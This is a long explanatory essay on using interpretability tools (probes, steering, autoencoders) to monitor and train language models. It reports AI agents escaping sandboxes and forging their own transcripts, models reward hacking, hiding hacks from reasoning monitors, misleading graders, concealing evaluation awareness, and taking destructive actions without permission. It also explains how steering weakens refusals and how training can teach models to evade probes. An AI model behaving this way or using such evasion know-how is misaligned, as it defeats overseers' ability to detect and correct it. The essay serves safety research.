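Developers are nonetheless starting to use probes for this purpose. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring. The layers above them are a language-model reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, and people respond to what these find.

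Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) gives some evidence that probes can catch cases that monitors of written reasoning miss. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire tested three of the most capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs. Its researchers found a direction associated with cheating by taking the difference in mean activations between simple, artificial code examples. The internet texts that activated this direction most included texts about gaming a speed test and about a program that hid information from its makers.

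A monitor's accuracy can be misleading when hacking is this common. If 96% of runs contain hacking, a monitor that flags every run is right 96% of the time. The more useful result is that the probes caught cases missed by language models monitoring the written reasoning, because those cases determine $q$. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so an independent measurement of that share would be worth having. The definition of hacking is also broad enough to include copying a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem, which is very different from trying to deceive someone.

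### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

Lindsey (2026) argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that monitoring models' written reasoning is becoming less dependable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved most of its attention from fully explaining networks to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including white-box monitoring.

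In the table, if the output monitor relies on written reasoning and its miss rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the remaining safeguards can miss at most 0.25%, instead of 0.5%, to keep the overall miss rate the same. Adding an independent probe that misses 10% would raise that limit to 2.5%.

The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (December 2026) similarly warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. Training accidents can contribute to this. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic mistakenly exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in around 8% of training episodes. It was at least the second such incident.

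In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day earlier. That monitoring wasn't running at the time, so turning on an existing safeguard would have helped more than inventing a new one.

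The investigators had to rely on about 1,300 transcripts, and the agents had looked for ways to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found small successful forgeries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it checked, and could not rule out that it had missed better ones. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report. OpenAI said the model was no longer available, even to its own researchers, so nobody could question it afterwards.

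Henry sees this as a reason to read models' internals. A protected copy of the transcripts would have solved the forgery problem more simply, but activation readings might have revealed plans that the agents never wrote down.

### What audits have found inside Claude

The best-documented attempts to find such unwritten content come from Anthropic's audits of models before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into short descriptions, to investigate puzzling behaviour the auditors had already noticed.

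Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the language of the coming answer well before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. They suggested that the model had concluded from weak clues that the user's first language was not English. The team therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not, and then found such examples in the data. This use of the tool is convincing because the deciding evidence came from the training data rather than from the tool's descriptions.

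In another case, a tool was rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception, but only when the model gave its answer. An independent method showed that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on it more than on the tool's result. Someone who read only the word "deception" might have concluded that the model had planned to mislead the user.

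The tool also found apparent reasoning about grading. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a program after being told not to, and added a variable declaring that it had used none. According to the tool's descriptions, the variable was a way to mislead a grader, but nothing in the model's written output indicated this.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a simpler version of this in Opus 4.6. They asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty, and used the change to steer the model at a single token, as in the carrot rhyme experiment. The model gave odd numbers more often, and steering with a random vector had less effect. Since the edit changed only how the descriptions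 presented the reward, this is decent evidence that how the model represented the reward influenced its choice.

### Unspoken evaluation awareness

The audit finding with the widest consequences concerned evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In a simple case, suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those. If evaluators observe misbehaviour in 0.1% of all test cases, the rate in real use is $0.1\%/(1-0.8) = 0.5\%$, so the other safeguards must stop five times the number of harmful acts implied by the test rate.

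To detect when Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested but did not say so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of its responses and generated a description at each one. A separate model checked whether any of the descriptions indicated that the situation was a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model 97% of the time.

The procedure was applied to sixteen evaluations and to ordinary use. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten evaluations, and on seven of those, the model's output never expressed suspicion of a test. The output expressed such suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on only one evaluation, in which the model has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer.

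The 5% threshold came from 50 transcripts of Anthropic employees using the model for programming. The procedure flagged two of these (4%), both about designing evaluations. But with so few transcripts, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%. Checking 50 descriptions per transcript also makes a false alarm more likely. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering one, the procedure would flag about 5% of transcripts by chance. A flag rate only slightly above 5% on an evaluation is therefore weak evidence.

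The overall pattern is more persuasive, because measured awareness changed as it should when the researchers varied the conditions. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, for instance by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone working in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although some of the differences were within the noise. Steering the model towards the idea that it was being tested raised measured awareness on all six evaluations tried, and steering away from the idea lowered it.

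On the blackmail evaluation, however, the procedure found less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because 50 tokens were a small sample of a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure for comparing evaluations, not for estimating how often a model thinks it is in a test. Evaluators cannot yet use it to supply the 80% figure in the example above, but they can use it to decide which tests to make more realistic.

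### Suppressing the awareness

Even if a model recognises a test, it may have behaved well for other reasons. One way to find out is to suppress its awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, edited the reasoning that models wrote during tests. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the models often wrote that they suspected they were being tested. Removing those remarks increased the rate of covert actions, and adding such remarks reduced it. So at least some of the good behaviour in those tests depended on the models' suspicion.

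If a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so, there is no text to remove, and researchers have to edit its activations. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, uses it as its motivating example. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's auditors subtracted a vector built from two matched prompts, one of which told the model it was being tested. They tried several steering strengths on nine alignment evaluations. On six, the model showed almost no awareness of being tested even before steering. On the other three, both spoken and measured awareness fell steadily as the steering became stronger.

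This shows that the edit reduces signs of awareness, which is necessary for the test but not enough to interpret its result. Suppose misbehaviour rises from 1% to 3% under steering. The model may have been behaving well because it recognised the test, or the vector may have damaged its refusals or its grasp of the situation. A comparison with random vectors of the same length helps distinguish these explanations. If misbehaviour instead stays at 1% with the original vector, the unsteered result deserves more trust, but only to the extent that the edit removed the awareness and not just the words that usually go with it. Steered activations also almost never match those of any real prompt, so the model may behave differently under steering than it would with a realistic prompt.

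### Finding a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether their descriptions help find the cause of bad behaviour in a case where the cause was already known. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

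An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model with different sets of tools. To succeed, it had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. Agents that could only talk to the model and read descriptions of its activations sometimes succeeded, although neither the agents nor the autoencoder's training had used the documents about the study. A typical successful agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea that connected them.

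This could matter to outside auditors, who rarely have access to the training data. But the descriptions didn't help agents find more of the odd habits, and they added nothing when an agent could search just the early training data, where a query for "reward model" quickly turned up the invented study. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the network revealed the motive, while others trained two thirds of the way through did not. Earlier research had shown where to look, which would not be true of an unknown motive. The grading may also favour the method slightly, because the researchers changed the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from internals.

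### Pragmatic interpretability and the problem of deception

Most of these uses don't require a complete explanation of the network. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why, over the previous year, their team moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. They choose problems where they have a comparative advantage and measure progress with empirical tests. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda names Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 as one of the cases that influenced him.

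The argument for this approach is that its results can be compared with those of simpler tools. The Gemini probes' developers, for example, could count missed attacks and false alarms and weigh them against the cost of running a language model. A partial explanation of a network might be more interesting, but judging how far it would let a developer relax an output filter is much harder.

Nanda and colleagues also concede, in a passage Henry quotes, that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", meaning those of large models that reason at length and act as agents in complex environments. Barez and colleagues likewise say it is unclear whether current methods are suited to the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

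Deception is the hardest of these to measure. A developer can collect and label thousands of requests for help with cyberattacks, but there is no comparable collection of cases in which a capable model deceived its developers for its own reasons without being caught. Tests have to use planted deception or scenarios in which a model is asked to lie, so nobody has a reliable value of $q$ for deception. Until someone does, the cautious assumption is that a probe misses everything the other monitors miss. Developers can still run such a probe, since an alarm may reveal a problem, but they shouldn't weaken another safeguard because the probe hasn't raised one.

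### Internal evidence in a risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows where evidence from internals could enter a real safety argument. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments on models it deliberately trained to be misaligned, an analysis of how it trained its current models, and an assessment of their alignment. Readings of activations are most directly relevant to that assessment, so they can support only part of the argument.

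That part is still important because Anthropic is less confident about what would happen if the claim were wrong. It rates catastrophic harm from such misalignment as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated" by other safeguards, including monitoring, sandboxes and human review of code, so the argument depends heavily on the misalignment being absent. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, which readings of unspoken awareness can help to check.

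Outsiders have had little opportunity to verify such readings. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written in March about Opus 4.6, drew on an unredacted report and other materials. For the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal version when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and expect different terms in future. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but made no redactions. Reviewers who have only a report can judge whether its argument follows from its evidence, but they can't rerun a probe with shuffled labels or check whether a steering vector had more effect than a random one.

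## Where editing and training on internals weaken other safeguards

Reading a model's activations doesn't change its behaviour, but editing them does, so earlier tests of the model's refusals may no longer apply after an edit. If developers train a model on what a tool reads from its activations, the tool may stop working.

### Harmless steering can weaken refusals

Steering can make a chatbot answer in a fixed format or stop refusing innocent requests, with little compute. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also affects safety in three chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it. They built two steering vectors for each model, using only harmless examples. The compliance vector came from 100 ordinary instructions, each paired with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer. The JSON vector was the average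 difference between activations on requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a text format that other programs can read.

The JSON vector raised the share of answers in valid JSON from 61–69% to 69–81% across the three models, and the compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless requests in all three. But when Xiong and colleagues gave the steered models 400 plainly harmful requests, every model produced more harmful answers with either vector. The compliance vector raised the share of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5% in Llama-3, and the JSON vector raised it from 0% to 11.5% in Llama-2.

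The compliance result is less surprising, since that vector was built to point away from refusal. It was still a bad trade for Llama-3, which had refused only 2 of 100 harmless requests. Eliminating those two refusals came with about 146 more harmful answers to the 400 harmful requests. Any output filter behind this model would receive 19 times as many harmful answers as before, so it would have to be 19 times as reliable to keep the total risk the same.

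Existing jailbreak methods also succeeded more often against the steered models. One method's success rate against Llama-2 rose from 77% to 95% with the compliance vector and to about 89% with the JSON vector. Some of the other comparisons used only 50 requests, so a rise from 10% to 14% there means two more successes.

### Why a formatting vector would affect refusals

Xiong and colleagues propose that steering makes harmful requests look more like ordinary ones inside the model. They found that a linear probe could separate harmful from harmless requests in the unsteered model. Suppose the model refuses whenever a score $\langle w, h\rangle$ is above some threshold, where $h$ is the activation and $w$ the direction that measures harmfulness. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activation changes the score to

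$$\langle w, h + \alpha v\rangle = \langle w, h\rangle + \alpha \langle w, v\rangle$$

If $\langle w, v\rangle$ is negative, every request's score falls by the same amount, whatever the purpose of $v$. Even a modest fall can make the model answer many more harmful requests. Suppose the scores of harmful requests are normally distributed, with a mean 2 points above the threshold and a standard deviation of 1. The model answers the roughly 2% that score below the threshold. Lowering every score by 1 point raises this to 16%, and lowering it by 1.7 points raises it to 38%.

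Xiong and colleagues looked for such a shift by using t-SNE to draw a two-dimensional map of the activations in a late layer, with a line separating harmful from harmless requests. Steering with the compliance vector moved 60.8% of the harmful requests to the harmless side, and steering with the JSON vector moved 58.2%. This is only rough evidence. t-SNE distorts large distances, so the line isn't necessarily a boundary the model uses. The two percentages are also almost the same, although the compliance vector caused the largest increases in harmful answers.

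In a token-by-token comparison, the steered and unsteered models' predictions differed most in the first few tokens of the answer. A chatbot usually commits to refusing or helping in those tokens, and the rest of the answer tends to follow from them. This may be enough to explain the JSON result, because a JSON answer starts with a curly bracket instead of the apology that often opens a refusal.

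### Random directions do it too

The damage might also have little to do with JSON or compliance. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) steered models in random directions and tested them on 100 harmful requests that the unsteered models always refused. Across 1,000 random directions, Llama3.1-8B gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 3.8%.

They then steered Llama3.1-8B with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, and the rate was again 4.6%. The most damaging features had harmless-sounding labels, such as "brand identity" and "providing a list of options". A feature for Portuguese made the model answer in Portuguese, as intended, but also made it comply with a request it had refused. A feature that broke the model's refusal of one request often didn't break its refusal of others. A developer therefore couldn't tell which features are safe from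 their labels or a handful of tests.

These edits were strong, with added vectors half to three quarters as long as a typical activation, and weaker steering should do less damage. But even at this strength, Llama3.1-8B's score on a standard knowledge test fell by less than one percentage point, so a developer who checked only the model's general abilities would have noticed almost no change.

The harmful features had almost no overlap with a direction known to control refusal. This counts against the simplest version of the threshold explanation, in which a vector does damage because it points away from refusal. Steering also did much more damage in early and middle layers than in late ones. Korznikov and colleagues think the added vectors disrupt the computation that leads to a refusal before it finishes. Both explanations could be partly right. Comparing the JSON vector with random vectors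 of the same length in the same model would show how much of its damage comes from its content.

### Retesting and constrained edits

Xiong and colleagues mainly recommend treating a steering vector like a software patch. Developers should test the steered model for safety before release, and again whenever they change the vector, its strength or the layers where they add it. The tests have to be large, because some edits break only a few refusals. If an edit makes a model answer 1% of harmful requests, a test with 100 harmful requests has a 37% chance of missing the problem. With 400, the chance is 2%.

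Another remedy is to take safety into account when building the vector. Xiong and colleagues tried deriving a compliance vector from a mixture of harmless and harmful requests. In preliminary tests, this vector did less damage than the original and kept the benefit on harmless requests.

The threshold formula also suggests a constrained edit, which removes the part of $v$ that changes the harmfulness score:

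$$v' = v - \frac{\langle w, v\rangle}{\langle w, w\rangle}\, w$$

For example, if $w = (1, 0)$ and $v = (-2, 3)$, then $v' = (0, 3)$, which leaves the score unchanged. This correction is easy and worth trying, but it protects only the one identified direction, and only at the layer of the edit. Applying it to the known refusal direction would hardly have changed the features that Korznikov and colleagues tested, because those features were already almost perpendicular to that direction. A corrected vector therefore needs the same retesting as any other.

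### Suppressing a warning sign in Claude Mythos Preview

Steering a model away from something dangerous may make it less safe, because a feature active during bad behaviour may also help restrain that behaviour. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in an overview of interpretability tools, says this happened with Claude Mythos Preview. By its account, when Anthropic blocked features for security risks and unsafe code, the model became "even more aggressive" because it could no longer think that an action was too risky.

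Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a coding session in which an early version lacked the credentials it needed to finish a task and looked for them in places it should not have searched. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed this feature and reran the session, the model didn't consider searching for credentials and worked on the task by ordinary means. When they amplified the feature, the model also searched less, but because it called the task unsafe and refused to continue.

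In some other situations, moderate amplification made a bad action more common, and stronger amplification made it less common again. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the idea of the action and a negative judgement of it. It proposes that moderate amplification mainly activates the idea, while stronger amplification triggers the model's refusals. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature support this explanation, since all were negative, including "disgusted" and "enraged", but the similarity was weak (a cosine of 0.13 for the closest).

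If this is right, suppressing the feature removes both the model's tendency to take the action and its tendency to object to it. That worked in this session, but it could backfire if something else prompted the action, since the objection would be gone. The blog's worry is therefore reasonable, even though its example is wrong. The result also shows that testing an edit at one strength isn't enough, because the same feature can encourage or prevent an action depending on the strength of the edit.

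Anthropic found a harmless-sounding edit that made the model more destructive. The researchers collected real coding sessions in which the model had, without permission, done something hard to reverse, such as deleting files. They cut each session off just before that action and let an earlier version of the model continue. Steering it towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering it towards frustration or paranoia, or towards traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist", had the opposite effect.

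In these sessions, the model's written deliberation was a safeguard because thinking an action through usually revealed the risk. The calm vectors weakened that safeguard and left less written reasoning for a monitor to read.

Side effects like these complicate the use of steering in safety tests. When Anthropic suppressed an earlier version's awareness of being tested, the model became modestly more willing to follow harmful system prompts and help with misuse. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Weakened refusals could explain this pattern just as well as the loss of test awareness, since refusals prevent the model from following harmful instructions. Anthropic also steered with random vectors as a control. It used a much lower strength than Korznikov and colleagues did, but steered at every layer instead of one.

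### What training on a readout rewards

Developers can also use a reading of a model's internals as a training signal, for example by giving the model less reward whenever a probe detects cheating. If $T$ is the reward for the task, $p(h)$ is the probe's score and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty, the total reward is

$$R = T - \lambda\, p(h)$$

Training makes whatever raises $R$ more likely. A model that cheats can raise $R$ by stopping, or by cheating with activations that the probe doesn't detect. Suppose cheating earns 3 points on the task, honest work earns 2, and the developer subtracts 2 points whenever the probe detects cheating. Detected cheating then earns 1 point in total, honest work earns 2, and undetected cheating earns 3.

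| What the model does | Task reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats, and the probe detects it | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Works honestly | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cheats, and the probe doesn't detect it | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The developer wants honest work (the second row), but undetected cheating (the third) earns the most reward. Training changes the model in small steps, so it may reach honest work first and stay there if undetected cheating would take too large a change. Longer training gives the model more chances to find undetected cheating. That outcome is worse than not using the probe in training, because the model still cheats and the probe no longer detects it. If honest work earned as much reward as cheating, undetected cheating would have no advantage, so fixing the task's reward is better than relying on the penalty.

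Training could defeat a linear probe the same way concept erasure does, by giving cheating and honest work the same average activation, even if a nonlinear classifier could still tell them apart.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates the critics' case with a model that is penalised when a probe detects it thinking about cats. During training, the model still earns reward for predicting text about cats, so it can learn to store the concept in a different direction. After training, it may use related concepts that the probe doesn't cover. Penalising those too damages the model's other uses of them, and the model may become useless before it stops thinking about cats. The same objection applies to tools that describe activations in words, since training could favour activations that these tools misdescribe.

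### What happened when the readout was text

The best measurements of this problem come from training on models' written reasoning. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that adding a monitor's verdict on the reasoning to the reward made agents more capable and better behaved, as long as the training pressure was light.

Google published an example of the problem in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released.

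| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. About 46 of those 126 were silent, compared with about 11 of the first 100. So the number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled, and other safeguards would have had to catch them.

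In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. It's less clear that the penalty caused the extra hacking, since ordinary training can also produce it if hacking earns reward. Google cites the run as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

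Training on activations is only partly like training on a model's written reasoning. A model can take a shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning, but something in its activations must still produce the shortcut, so if one tool stops detecting it, another might find it. Changing activations may also disrupt the model more than omitting a sentence would, because the same directions serve many purposes. Both differences make activations seem safer to train on.

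Other differences make training against a probe riskier than training against a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Because text consists of separate words, training has to find better wording by trial and error. Activations are continuous, so if the developer lets training use the probe's derivatives, it can compute which small changes would lower the score fastest. Google could also discover the silent hacks by comparing the reasoning with the finished solutions. If a probe stops flagging a behaviour, the developer has no readable record to check and needs another way to find out whether the behaviour has stopped.

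### When probes survive training

*RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) tested activation monitors by rewarding models for evading them while still producing harmful text. Monitors that averaged their scores over all the tokens were vulnerable, even though the training didn't use the monitors' gradients, while those that used the highest score or an attention mechanism were mostly robust. Google DeepMind chose similar designs for its Gemini probes because they work better on long prompts, so developers may get some of this protection without intending to.

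In one case, a model completely evaded a robust monitor, but its answers had become useless to anyone seeking harmful help, so the monitor correctly did not flag them. This case resembles the second row of the table, and it shows why a developer has to check the model's behaviour separately before deciding what a falling probe score means.

Gupta and Jenner describe their work as a stress test, not a realistic assessment of ordinary training. A developer would normally reward a model for stopping the harmful behaviour, not for continuing it. Their results are therefore better evidence of which monitors can fail than of how often they would.

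Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues that people have been too quick to give up on using interpretability in training. Goodfire agrees that simply training a model to lower a probe's score fails. But to reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), it used a probe running on a frozen copy of the model as a reward. This lowered the hallucination rate and kept working through billions of tokens of training. To Goodfire's surprise, the probe could also still detect hallucinations in the trained model's activations.

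The frozen copy helps because the model in training can't change the copy's activations directly. The model can affect the reward only by writing text that the copy then reads. This removes the easiest way to reach the case in the third row, although the model could still learn to write false statements that the copy doesn't recognise as false.

The drawback is that the reward no longer depends on anything the trained model represents internally but doesn't write down. This matters little for hallucinations, since the false statement is in the text. It would matter a great deal if a model had a deceptive plan that it never wrote down, because the frozen copy would receive only innocent text. Goodfire's result is therefore encouraging for problems that show up in what a model writes, but weaker evidence about hidden ones.

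### Choosing what a model learns

Goodfire's larger aim, which it calls intentional design, is to control what a model learns from each training example. At present, developers train a model, test it, adjust the training data and try again. The model can learn things from the data that nobody intended, and the tests may miss them. In Goodfire's example, training a model on many maths solutions written in the style of a pirate makes it better at maths but also makes it talk like a pirate.

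To see both lessons in advance, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder. For feature $i$, with direction $d_i$ and strength $z_{i,t}$ at token $t$, it calculates

$$a_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{i,t}\, \langle d_i, g_t\rangle$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient that training computes for the activation at that token and $T$ is the number of tokens. The features with the largest values are the ones that the example would change most. A person could then choose to keep the maths and drop the pirate talk, or a language model could make such choices for every example by following written principles.

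Goodfire says that removing the pirate directions from the gradient eventually fails to stop the pirate talk, because the data still reward it and the model finds another way to produce it. Critics raise the same objection, and Goodfire responds by avoiding methods that "fight" the training process. It reports that some ways of modifying the gradient have kept working so far, and names patterning as one of its inspirations. Patterning changes the training data, so the model has no penalty to evade. But changing the data can also have side effects. Patterning made one reward model worse at judging answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous.

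The case for intentional design is strongest where developers would otherwise rely on trial and error. They already shape what models learn, and they would probably do it better if they could see the unintended lessons. But this depends on finding the right features, and autoencoders trained from different random seeds find quite different ones. Goodfire itself says its current techniques can shape only relatively simple behaviours. Independent replications of its results would help.

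### Keeping some tools out of training

If developers use interpretability in training, they may lose it as an independent check on the finished model. Goodfire suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. The training tools have to run all the time, so they need to use little compute, as sparse autoencoders do. A test before release happens once, so it can use slower, more thorough tools, such as models that answer questions about activations.

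Holding back some tools for testing works only if they fail in different ways from the tools used in training. In Gupta and Jenner's experiments, a model that had learned to evade one probe also partly evaded a new probe of the same design, even though the new probe had been trained on the altered model. Holding back a second linear probe would therefore give limited protection. Goodfire acknowledges a deeper version of this problem, since its most successful tools share assumptions about how models represent things. It puts more hope in flexible tools that can read a wider range of representations, but calls all the possible solutions hypothetical for now.

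Anthropic was more cautious with Claude Mythos Preview. It monitored dictionary features during training and sometimes fixed problems it found this way, but never used the features as a direct training signal. One training task required the model to delete some files, but a bug left it without a tool for doing so. The model emptied the files instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. A developer can fix a task like this without penalising the feature.

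Fixing a model's problems until an alarm based on its internal features stops going off selects for models that don't trigger the alarm. Suppose each retrained version has a 50% chance of behaving better, a 45% chance of triggering the alarm again and a 5% chance of misbehaving in a way the features don't reveal. A developer who retrains until the alarm is silent ends up with hidden misbehavior 5 times in 55, or about 9% of the time. Penalizing the features directly would probably be worse, because it would push training towards hidden misbehavior and raise the 5%.

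## Who gains when the tools are public

Researchers publish most interpretability tools and findings, often with the code. Developers who want more capable models can use them, and so can people who want to misuse existing ones. Publication can help safety research and still raise the total risk if it helps these other users more.

### The defender's advantage

*The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (Hobbhahn, 2022) argues that these tools help safety more than they help anyone build stronger AI. It draws a comparison with biosecurity, where researchers may have to create a more dangerous virus to learn how to defend against it, with no guarantee that they will find a vaccine. Hobbhahn thinks interpretability is more like developing a vaccine against a whole family of viruses, which doesn't require creating a more dangerous one first.

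His first reason is speed. If a tool reveals that a model is dangerous, its developer can switch the model off immediately, whereas someone who wants a more capable model still has to work out an improvement. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a 2023 post that Hobbhahn co-wrote, replies that understanding a network better helps people align it and strengthen it about equally. The commenter compares this to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into a part for reactors and a part for bombs. Who gains probably depends on the tool. A probe that detects harmful requests can be used directly in a monitor and seems unlikely to make the model smarter. A discovery about how networks learn is more likely to help both sides, and Hobbhahn accepts that understanding one phenomenon very well may give defenders almost no advantage.

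He also points out that researchers can use the tools without building a stronger model or releasing one. The tools work on small networks, on parts of networks and during training. But they may not work on a very capable, deceptive model, as Hobbhahn acknowledges. A commenter on his post adds that a future model trained on the internet will learn how published tools work and what researchers expect to see, and that a misaligned model could use this to mislead researchers. The commenter would rather keep the best tools in an offline library.

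Reading about a probe doesn't give a model control over its own activations. In the experiments by Gupta and Jenner, models learned to evade monitors because training rewarded them for it. The objection is more serious if models help to build monitors or train their successors, since they could then act on what they had read. Testing before release is also limited because real use brings unfamiliar inputs. Barez and colleagues warn that tools can fail silently on such inputs. For example, a steering vector that stops working produces no error message.

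Hobbhahn next argues that interpretability is general. The idea of circuits, groups of connected components that do a job together, carried over from image networks to language models. But a general tool is useful to everyone. Goodfire, for instance, offers customers one platform for both improving and monitoring their models. Shovelain and Mckernon (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, come close to the opposite view. They consider narrow studies of a single model safer because the results are unlikely to help anyone improve other models. They also think it is safer to study a model's values than its plans, since developers could use findings about its planning to make it plan better.

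Finally, Hobbhahn thinks safety research needs interpretability more than capability research does. Capability researchers can try things and keep whatever raises the score, but a good score doesn't rule out deception. So far, though, safety research has relied little on interpretability. Potts wrote in August 2025 that most gains had come from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design. Capability research may also need interpretability more in future, because trial and error becomes more expensive as models grow. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, already argue that further progress requires understanding models' internals more deeply.

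### The case for keeping some research private

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supports interpretability research but expects it to become dangerous if it succeeds. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he guesses that the field was not yet close to findings that would greatly improve capabilities. But he expects that a field successful enough to matter for safety would find serious capability improvements before it solved the safety problem, and that researchers would have to start working privately before then. This order may be because aiming a powerful system at a chosen goal is probably harder than building it, as the commenter who mentioned quantum mechanics suggests.

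Soares would like a network of researchers across organisations who share findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He accepts that secrecy slows research, and thinks it is much more important to keep direct capability research private.

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn replies that interpretability is partly software, which improves as thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix small things. In 1a3orn's view, secrecy gives up these improvements, and people overlook that loss only if they imagine interpretability as a single great insight. In 1a3orn's example, good public tools might put capabilities six months further ahead in five years, but everyone could look inside their models fairly easily. 1a3orn prefers that to a world with neither the tools nor the extra progress.

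Public access has also exposed mistakes. Anthropic had released four of its autoencoders, so Lek and colleagues could measure how many claims in natural-language descriptions of activations had no support in the text. A private network would have fewer people looking for such errors, and a tool that wrongly reassures its users can do harm too.

Soares's plan has two further problems. Researchers would have to recognise a dangerous finding before publishing it, but they may not learn what it can be used for until years later. Secrecy would also be voluntary. A commenter on Soares's post points out that the people most worried about AI would hold back while others carried on, so the least worried researchers might make the fastest progress.

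### What capability research has gained

The best-documented case involves induction heads, which help a transformer continue repeated sequences. Researchers described them in 2021 and 2022. By December 2022, Fu, Dao and colleagues had used the findings to design a new kind of layer for state space models (*Hungry Hungry Hippos*).

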